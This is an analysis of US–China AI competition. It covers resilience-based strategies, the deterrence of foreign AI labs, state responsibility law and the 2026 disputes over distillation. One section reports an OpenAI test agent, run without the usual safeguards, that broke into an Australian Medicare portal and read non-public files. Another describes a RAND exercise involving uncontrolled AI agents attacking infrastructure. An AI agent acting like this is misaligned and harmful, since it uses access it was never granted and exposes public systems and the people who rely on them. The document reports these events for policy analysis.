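The second part also weakens the incentive to race. In the earlier worked example, where winning was worth 100 and losing −50, a country should hold back if each racer adds a risk above 5.5% when its rival holds back, or above 6.8% when its rival races. If both countries become better at countering each other's AI, so that winning is worth only 70 and losing −20, these thresholds fall to 2.8% and 4.2%. Both governments would then hold back at some levels of risk that would previously have led them to race.

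Rideout also rests on assumptions, chiefly that countermeasures can arrive in time. According to the review, the paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI to speed them up. The reviewer sees a contradiction because the paper criticises MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but relies on the new centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. The contradiction is only partial, because a new missile needs factories and flight tests that spies can observe, although a new cyberweapon may need neither.

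The strategy could still alarm Beijing. Mueller argues that most measures for protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, and backup generators clearly add none. But to someone who believes in MAIM, a well-protected American project looks like one that China can no longer stop. Soviet and American leaders had a similar worry about missile defence before the ABM Treaty. Unlike missile defence, hardening a data centre doesn't protect cities from nuclear retaliation, so China would still have its nuclear deterrent. Whether that would reassure Chinese leaders depends on how much they fear attacks short of invasion.

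### Mazarr's restraint and assurance

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" puts more weight on reassurance. Besides promising not to attack China's AI projects, the United States would explain its posture openly and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

His plan centres on resilience, which extends well beyond AI facilities to cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice in running essential services with damaged systems. He also wants each side to keep many different ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. He intends this to serve the same purpose as the guaranteed retaliation that, in his view, kept the nuclear peace.

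Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programme while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. These aims conflict, because if China also hid and dispersed parts of its programme, each country would find it harder to learn what it needed to know about the other. Each could reveal the scale of its computing and conceal only the location of backups and security systems, but even this partial disclosure would help spies and saboteurs.

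Mutual restraint may also weaken as AGI comes closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies, and then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't monitor its own AI companies can't prove that it is complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state tempted to cheat to be first must also expect to be caught and punished. When both states think AGI is near, little time remains to punish cheating. The model allows penalties that take effect after AGI arrives, but a state that has won the race may be strong enough to ignore them.

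### Jackson's case for endurance

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) covers a different kind of resilience, the ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse, whoever causes them. Jackson wants countries to build this resilience and argues that it could give them an advantage. He compares reaching advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries use the technology and bear its harms. In his view, the country that accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the damage does best.

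In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90. The winner then gains 10 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 85.5, gains 14.5. If the runner-up starts seven months late, its total gain overtakes the winner's in just under two years. If AI accidents raise the winner's costs to 102 a year, the winner loses 2 while the runner-up gains 3.1. But if the winner's costs are only 20, the runner-up needs about 47 years to catch up, so endurance matters most when AI does nearly as much harm as good.

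Jackson recommends mostly unglamorous measures. Companies would limit how fast AI agents can act and which systems they can reach. Power and water companies would keep manual controls that work without AI. Data centre operators would learn to shut down one misbehaving system without disconnecting all their customers, which is hard when many customers share machines.

Such measures should also help against deliberate attack. A power company that can operate without AI after an accident can also do so after sabotage. Jackson notes that most of these measures work without anyone having to establish who caused the damage, a difficulty that undermines retaliation. They are also unlikely to alarm a rival. They would not keep a frontier project's weights from a determined intelligence service, though, and Jackson doesn't propose them for that purpose.

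### If the first lead is decisive

Resilience is worth much less if whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive and lasting advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, assumes the winner would gain such an advantage and concludes that democracies have to stay ahead. A February 2026 RAND report describes two views. One is that rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead erodes and only the speed is uncertain. The other is that AGI could let the leader entrench its position permanently. The report observes that people often argue from competing intuitions, without a shared way to tell a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

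If the second view is right, Rideout would keep American data centres running while China pulled away, and the countermeasures would arrive after the weapons they were meant to counter. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could confront one side with strategic defeat. He expects his plan to withstand such shocks, but resilience and the threat of retaliation would be under far more strain if the leader's advantage were decisive. Jackson explicitly sets aside the case of a massive and durable advantage. His runner-up catches up because both countries receive the same yearly benefits, and it would never catch up if the winner's benefits kept growing faster.

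If G rises from 100 to 1,000 in the sabotage example, the inequality requires protection to keep s below 0.35% instead of 3.5%, which few defenders could promise against a superpower.

If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the follower from invasion, the follower would still have a deterrent for resilience to preserve. But its leaders might not share his confidence. If they don't, and the leading programme secures its model weights to SL5, the follower can no longer count on catching up by copying the winning model, so it has more reason to consider sabotage or war.

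## What changes when the rival is a company

A company that fears falling behind in AI can only raise money, hire engineers, cut its prices or ask its government for help, whereas a government can consider sabotage or war. Although a company is much weaker than a state, a threat against it works only if the demand is clear, detection is likely, the harm outweighs the gain, and the company is safe if it complies. Foreign labs meet some of these conditions better than governments do, and others much worse.

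### Testing the four conditions on a lab

Clear rules are easier to set for a company than for a state. An export regulation can name the product, the buyer and the penalty, and a company's lawyers can ask the regulator what an unclear phrase means. But a foreign lab must also obey its own country's laws. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese organisations. A Chinese lab that cut off a Chinese partner at Washington's request could face punishment at home.

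Labs advertise their progress, and a listed lab such as Zhipu must publish its accounts, so outsiders can learn a lot about a lab's products and finances. But they would struggle to find out how much of its research the lab has automated.

How much a threat would hurt a company depends on what it values and who owns it. A foreign government can deny a lab chips, customers, visas for its staff or a listing on its stock exchanges. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, would suffer badly if it lost its foreign customers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, would probably be hurt much less. Every lab needs chips, and Chinese labs have few good substitutes for American ones, so cutting off chips is probably the most serious threat.

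No penalty can cost a company more than everything it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion and expects a forbidden project to add $30 billion. A foreign government has an 80% chance of detecting the project and, if it does, a 50% chance of acting. Even if the government threatens to destroy the company, the expected loss is only $20 billion (40% of $50 billion), so the lab goes ahead. To deter it, the government would have to make punishment more than 60% likely, or threaten the executives personally with arrest or frozen bank accounts.

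The last condition, that labs which comply must be spared the penalty, is the hardest to meet with foreign labs. American chip controls apply to China as a whole, so a Chinese lab that did everything Washington asked would still be unable to buy the best chips. If a violation has a 90% chance of being detected and the government acts on 80% of detections, a penalty deters violations whose gain is less than 72% of the harm the penalty does. If country-wide rules also have a 60% chance of doing the same harm to a lab that complies, that threshold falls to 12%. Washington could reward compliant labs with chip licences, but it would then be supplying the industry it wants to hold back.

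### Who can promise to stop, and who can hit back

Even a lab that wants to comply may be unable to make a reliable promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors lost their seats, so they might have been unable to keep any promise they had made to a foreign government that week.

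If a lab stops a project, the work may still continue, because its engineers can take what they know to a competitor. A government can at least make a promise on behalf of all its labs, although its control over them may be imperfect.

Labs have some ways to hit back. They can sue, as the phone maker Xiaomi did after the Pentagon put it on a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge in Washington blocked the decision in March, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May. A lab can also publish a model's weights, so that nobody can suppress it. American suppliers may help too, as when Nvidia lobbies against chip controls that cost it sales. None of this would frighten a government much, and a lab's most powerful means of retaliation is its own state.

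| | State | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| What it values | Survival, territory, the leaders' hold on power | Revenue, chips, staff, foreign markets, a stock-market listing |
| The most it can lose | Almost everything, in a nuclear war | The value of the company, plus whatever its executives personally risk |
| Who can promise restraint | The head of government, as far as the government controls its labs | Executives and directors, if investors, staff and the government agree |
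| How it can retaliate | Force, cyberattacks, sanctions, detaining foreigners | Lawsuits, lobbying, publishing its model, appealing to its government |
| What happens if it collapses | Disorder that may endanger its neighbours | Competitors hire its staff and carry on |

### When punishing a company brings in its government

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within about three weeks it had stopped its main operations because it could not get American parts. President Trump then said that he and Xi Jinping were working to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by Washington.

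The ban on ZTE worked as compellence. The demand was clear, the harm was immediate and ZTE could escape it by giving way. But Xi's involvement turned a regulatory penalty into a matter between two presidents. Beijing also saw from the ban how dangerous it was to depend on American parts, and Chinese leaders called more strongly for self-reliance afterwards.

The case of Huawei, another telecoms company, went worse for everyone. In December 2018 Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. Nine days later China detained two Canadians. China denied any connection but released them almost three years later, within hours of Meng's release. American export restrictions cut Huawei's revenue by nearly 30% in 2021, but the company survived and is now one of China's main designers of AI chips.

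So far, punishing a company has been a poor way to deter its government. It might work if the government wanted the company to succeed and could stop the behaviour that led to the punishment. Otherwise the government may let a small start-up fail and support its competitors, or treat the punishment of a large company as an attack on the nation. Chinese leaders would be much more likely to retaliate for DeepSeek, now a national symbol, than for a little-known start-up.

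### Lessons from hackers and arms suppliers

Governments have tried to deter other private actors abroad, with mixed results. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, are a good comparison because many work from countries that tolerate them. In May 2021 an attack by the DarkSide gang shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the American East Coast. The gang announced under American pressure that it was closing, but security researchers think it soon resumed work as BlackMatter. Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, in January 2022 after American requests. This cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

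Disrupting ransomware gangs' operations has worked better than threatening them. In February 2024 police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active gang. LockBit was back online within a week but never fully recovered. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to all gangs fell by about a third that year. A frontier lab would find it much harder to reopen under a new name, because it needs data centres, suppliers and paying customers. But its government has far more reason to protect it than to protect a gang, since a lab pays taxes, employs thousands of people and may be useful to the armed forces.

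The weapons trade shows how much depends on the home government. The United States has repeatedly sanctioned the Chinese businessman Li Fangwei since the 2000s, accusing him of selling missile parts to Iran. In 2014 it offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Prosecutors said he kept trading through a changing set of front companies, and China never handed him over.

Israel went much further against the German scientists who were building rockets for Egypt in the early 1960s. Its agents sent them letter bombs and threatened their families. The campaign frightened some of the scientists but damaged Israel's relations with West Germany. Most had left Egypt by the mid-1960s, partly because West Germany offered them good jobs at home. An AI lab also depends on a small number of specialists, and a government could hire them away without the risks of attacking the lab.

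### When a company's act counts as its state's

If one state breaks its international obligations to another, the injured state may take countermeasures. These are steps short of force that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade commitment. It may take them only against a state responsible for the wrong. A government that wants to respond to a foreign lab in this way therefore has to show that the lab's act was legally an act of the lab's state.

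The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. Three of them matter most for labs:

- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries and armed forces. Everything they do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their orders.
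- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs a prison. Only what they do in that role counts.
- Article 8 covers people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

Article 8 is hard to satisfy. The United States helped to finance, train, arm and organise the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice still did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

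If a private lab's AI agent breaks into a foreign power company and nobody in government ordered the intrusion, none of the three articles applies. The government could still make the act its own by endorsing it afterwards, as Iran did after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

Owning shares in a company does not make a state responsible for what the company does. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities invested in Zhipu in 2025, and a state-backed investor owns 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. An accuser would still have to show that officials used their position to direct the intrusion.

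A military contract doesn't by itself make a lab's conduct the state's either. A lab that sells a chatbot to an army is in much the same legal position as a firm that sells it lorries. But if the army hired the lab to break into foreign networks and directed the work, the intrusion would be the state's act under Article 8, though the lab's work on consumer products would not. The decisive evidence that the army directed the intrusion might be one telephone call, which an outsider is unlikely to hear.

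A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act, under the separate duty of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate other states' rights.

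Under this duty, a government that knew its lab's AI agents were attacking foreign networks would have to take reasonable steps to stop them, but would not have to guarantee success. States disagree about how far the duty binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands, for instance, accept it as law, while the United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support a general obligation. A UN group of experts included a similar rule in its 2015 report, but only as a voluntary norm.

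### Armed force against a civilian company

Bombing a data centre in another country is a use of force against that country, even if a company owns the data centre. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. China and the United States can each veto authorisation, so self-defence is the remaining legal basis.

Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model might later be dangerous. Some governments claim a right to act before an imminent attack. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no choice of means. A forecast that a lab will produce superintelligence next year falls well short of that test. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor.

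An actual attack by a company's agents might be different. Lawyers disagree about whether a private group can commit an armed attack in the Charter's sense if no state is responsible for it. The United States and some other states say that a victim may strike such a group abroad if the host government is unwilling or unable to stop it. Even on that view, force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the harm would have to be comparable to that of a military attack, which excludes the theft of files.

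In a war that has already begun, attackers must still distinguish military targets from civilian ones. A data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The legality of attacking Amazon's site in Bahrain therefore depends partly on whether it ran American military work, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed. Even if it did, the attackers would have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including the loss of services they relied on. Engineers at an AI company remain civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

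### How close labs are to their governments

American officials who see Chinese labs as arms of the state can point to Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The government also encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology under a national strategy of military-civil fusion. In January 2025 Washington put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organisations, for allegedly helping China's military to modernise. That June an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, but published no evidence.

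The labs' revenues, however, suggest that they are focused on winning customers. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, according to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, and Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in "Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy" (2021) that American accounts often exaggerate the strategy's success. A company focused on winning customers may still be unable to refuse an order from the security services, but a law that allows such an order is not evidence that anyone has given one.

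A Chinese analyst could make a similar case about American labs. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), and Google, OpenAI and xAI received comparable ones. In June 2025, the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents require companies to put government orders first, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs. American surveillance law can also compel communications companies to help monitor foreigners abroad.

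Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting in court. Their dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and he formalised the decision on 3 March 2026. The designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

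Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company. It found that the Pentagon had misapplied one law and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority did not require proof that Anthropic had hostile motives. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

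The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). MeriTalk reports that seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic, warning that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

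The dispute is good evidence that an American lab can refuse its own military and survive, at least for a while. No Chinese lab is known to have done the same. But refusing hurt Anthropic, which may make other labs more willing to agree, and the Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's competitors. It would therefore be reasonable for Beijing to expect the Pentagon to have access to frontier AI, though it would be wrong to treat Anthropic as a branch of the Pentagon.

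### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 a foreign lab harmed a government without anyone intending it. In an internal test, OpenAI had told an AI agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then tried a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

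OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a mailbox for public reports of security flaws, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of it only nine days after the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

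The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, after complaining directly to Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

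On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent tests of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another proposal, which would make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

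Under the rules of state responsibility, the breach was not an act of the United States. Nothing suggests that the US government ordered it or knew about it at the time, so even a failure of due diligence would be hard to show. Australia could deal with the breach as a regulatory matter, and its alliance with the United States made this easier.

Threatening OpenAI with punishment for hacking would not have prevented the breach, because nobody at the company had decided to hack anything. At most, a threat could have made OpenAI confine and monitor its agents more carefully. The proposed offence targets negligence in confining and monitoring agents.

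Detection is a bigger problem, since Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. If the penalty for a reported breach is too high, companies will keep quiet. Suppose a hidden breach has a 5% chance of coming to light and the fine for concealing one is $100 million. A company that cares only about money will report a breach only if reporting costs it less than $5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that reporting was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which should encourage reporting.

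Australia's main leverage is access to its market. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the new rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. But Australia is a small part of most labs' business, and its government also wants their technology. A threat to exclude a lab would be more believable if several countries made it together.

### Working out who is responsible

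The agent had read non-public files, and the company had said nothing for almost three months. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese lab and the portal had belonged to the American government, the same facts would have looked much like espionage.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how much could depend on knowing who is behind an attack. Predd and colleagues report four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players do not at first know who is responsible. A week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

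The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If it wrongly blamed China for an accident, it could start a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

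This finding is fairly robust because it depends more on the players' reasoning than on how many chose each option. Still, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the scenario's designers deliberately left the culprit unclear.

The players' main suspects did not include a company that had lost control of its own agent, as OpenAI had in Australia. Such a company would probably know more than any government about what had happened, and might be able to shut the agent down. It would also have reason to fear lawsuits, prosecution and a collapse in its share price. The players wanted investigators to be able to identify an agent's owner quickly and tell an accident from an attack. In the meantime, they favoured measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

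## The 2026 dispute over copying American models

In 2026 American companies and officials accused several Chinese labs of copying American models on a huge scale, and the US government threatened to punish them. The dispute is the closest recent test of whether a government can deter a foreign lab, because copying a competitor's model is deliberate, unlike the breach of the Australian portal, and a lab can decide to stop.

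### What distillation is

The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog, a 9% chance of showing a wolf and almost no chance of showing a lorry, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries.

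A commercial chatbot usually gives its customers only text, so developers now mostly just send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers and train the student to write similar ones. Answers with step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Developers can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and then train the student to earn higher grades.

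Most distillation is uncontroversial. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which the companies mostly accept as long as the results don't compete with their products. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

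The Chinese labs were allegedly building competing products, which the American companies' terms of service forbid. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training, mainly by supplying good training data. It cannot copy a whole model. The original model's owner keeps the weights, and the developer using distillation still needs a base model, chips and skilled staff.

### The accusations, from February to September

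Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, made the first detailed accusations. The company said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

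OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google said attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models had increased over the past year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

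In July the dispute reached the White House. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, and American technology shares fell, according to Semafor. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used such servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that if Chinese distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. TechCentral reported that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures if American action substantively harmed Chinese interests.

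On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI joined the dispute by publishing an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. According to CNN, China's embassy in Washington called the American claims about distillation a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry.

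Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers, covering at least seven labs. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the total for Alibaba, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the totals for several other labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
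|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |

The difference between the February and September columns is not a reliable measure of growth, because the columns may cover periods of different lengths and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation.

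Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, one question came from a user who Anthropic thought was probably in the Chinese armed forces. The user asked about the behaviour of a person tracked by hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

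### What Washington did next

By the end of November the United States had taken several steps against Chinese AI companies, but there was no public sign of a sanction or an Entity List designation for distillation itself.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing Google's AI trade secrets, but a court later threw out the espionage counts and he received a one-year prison sentence, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). His case concerned more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, not distillation. The sanctions prohibit Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five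 Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security published an order that removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies' computers and bars those agencies from buying services built on it. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) attributes the order to the risk that sensitive data would reach China. The secretary had signed it on 26 June, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, weeks before the White House accused Moonshot.

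The Commerce Department then filed a new chip rule on 16 November, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies cannot freely import the best Nvidia chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. They also need a licence to ship any such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, through which chips might reach China, unless the recipient is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved recipients.

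The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for research or a small product, but training a frontier model takes many thousands. The rule requires a licence rather than banning the trade, and companies have 90 days to adjust, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

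A few days later, the Commerce Department used the Entity List against suppliers of computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department added Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and six others in South-East Asia because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, though it did not say that they had done so. Anyone sending a listed company goods covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it lacked a provision for chips made abroad, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that other rules already cover such chips.

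### How good the evidence is

Several organisations independently report distillation. Toner, who is sceptical of some claims about its effects, told the Senate there was strong evidence of it. In February Anthropic explained in general terms how it had identified each lab. It matched internet addresses and the technical data sent with requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying records. Anthropic competes with these labs and used the episode to argue for export controls, but it also has the best view of its own customers.

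Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance, but this does not rule out that it used some of Claude's answers.

The agencies' advisory adds authority but little evidence that anyone outside government can test. It includes no underlying data, and some of its dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI published its weights under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

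The agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew matters most politically, but they don't explain how they reached it. A government may well notice when its leading labs all depend on foreign models. But knowing about a breach of an American company's terms of service is very different from ordering one, and knowledge alone would not make the labs' conduct attributable to the Chinese state under the rules of state responsibility.

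It is unsettled whether distillation is theft. It breaches a contract, but whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security's article, which favours punishment. The article also acknowledges that American labs face a charge of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

### How much of China's progress it explains

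The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI. But Toner says public information does not show how much distillation matters, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs are so close behind American ones. She calls Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative", and notes that labs can also learn from hacked files and from researchers who change jobs.

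If an average exchange yields 2,000 tokens of useful text, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to only about 2%. Distilled text on this scale could not replace pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of general text.

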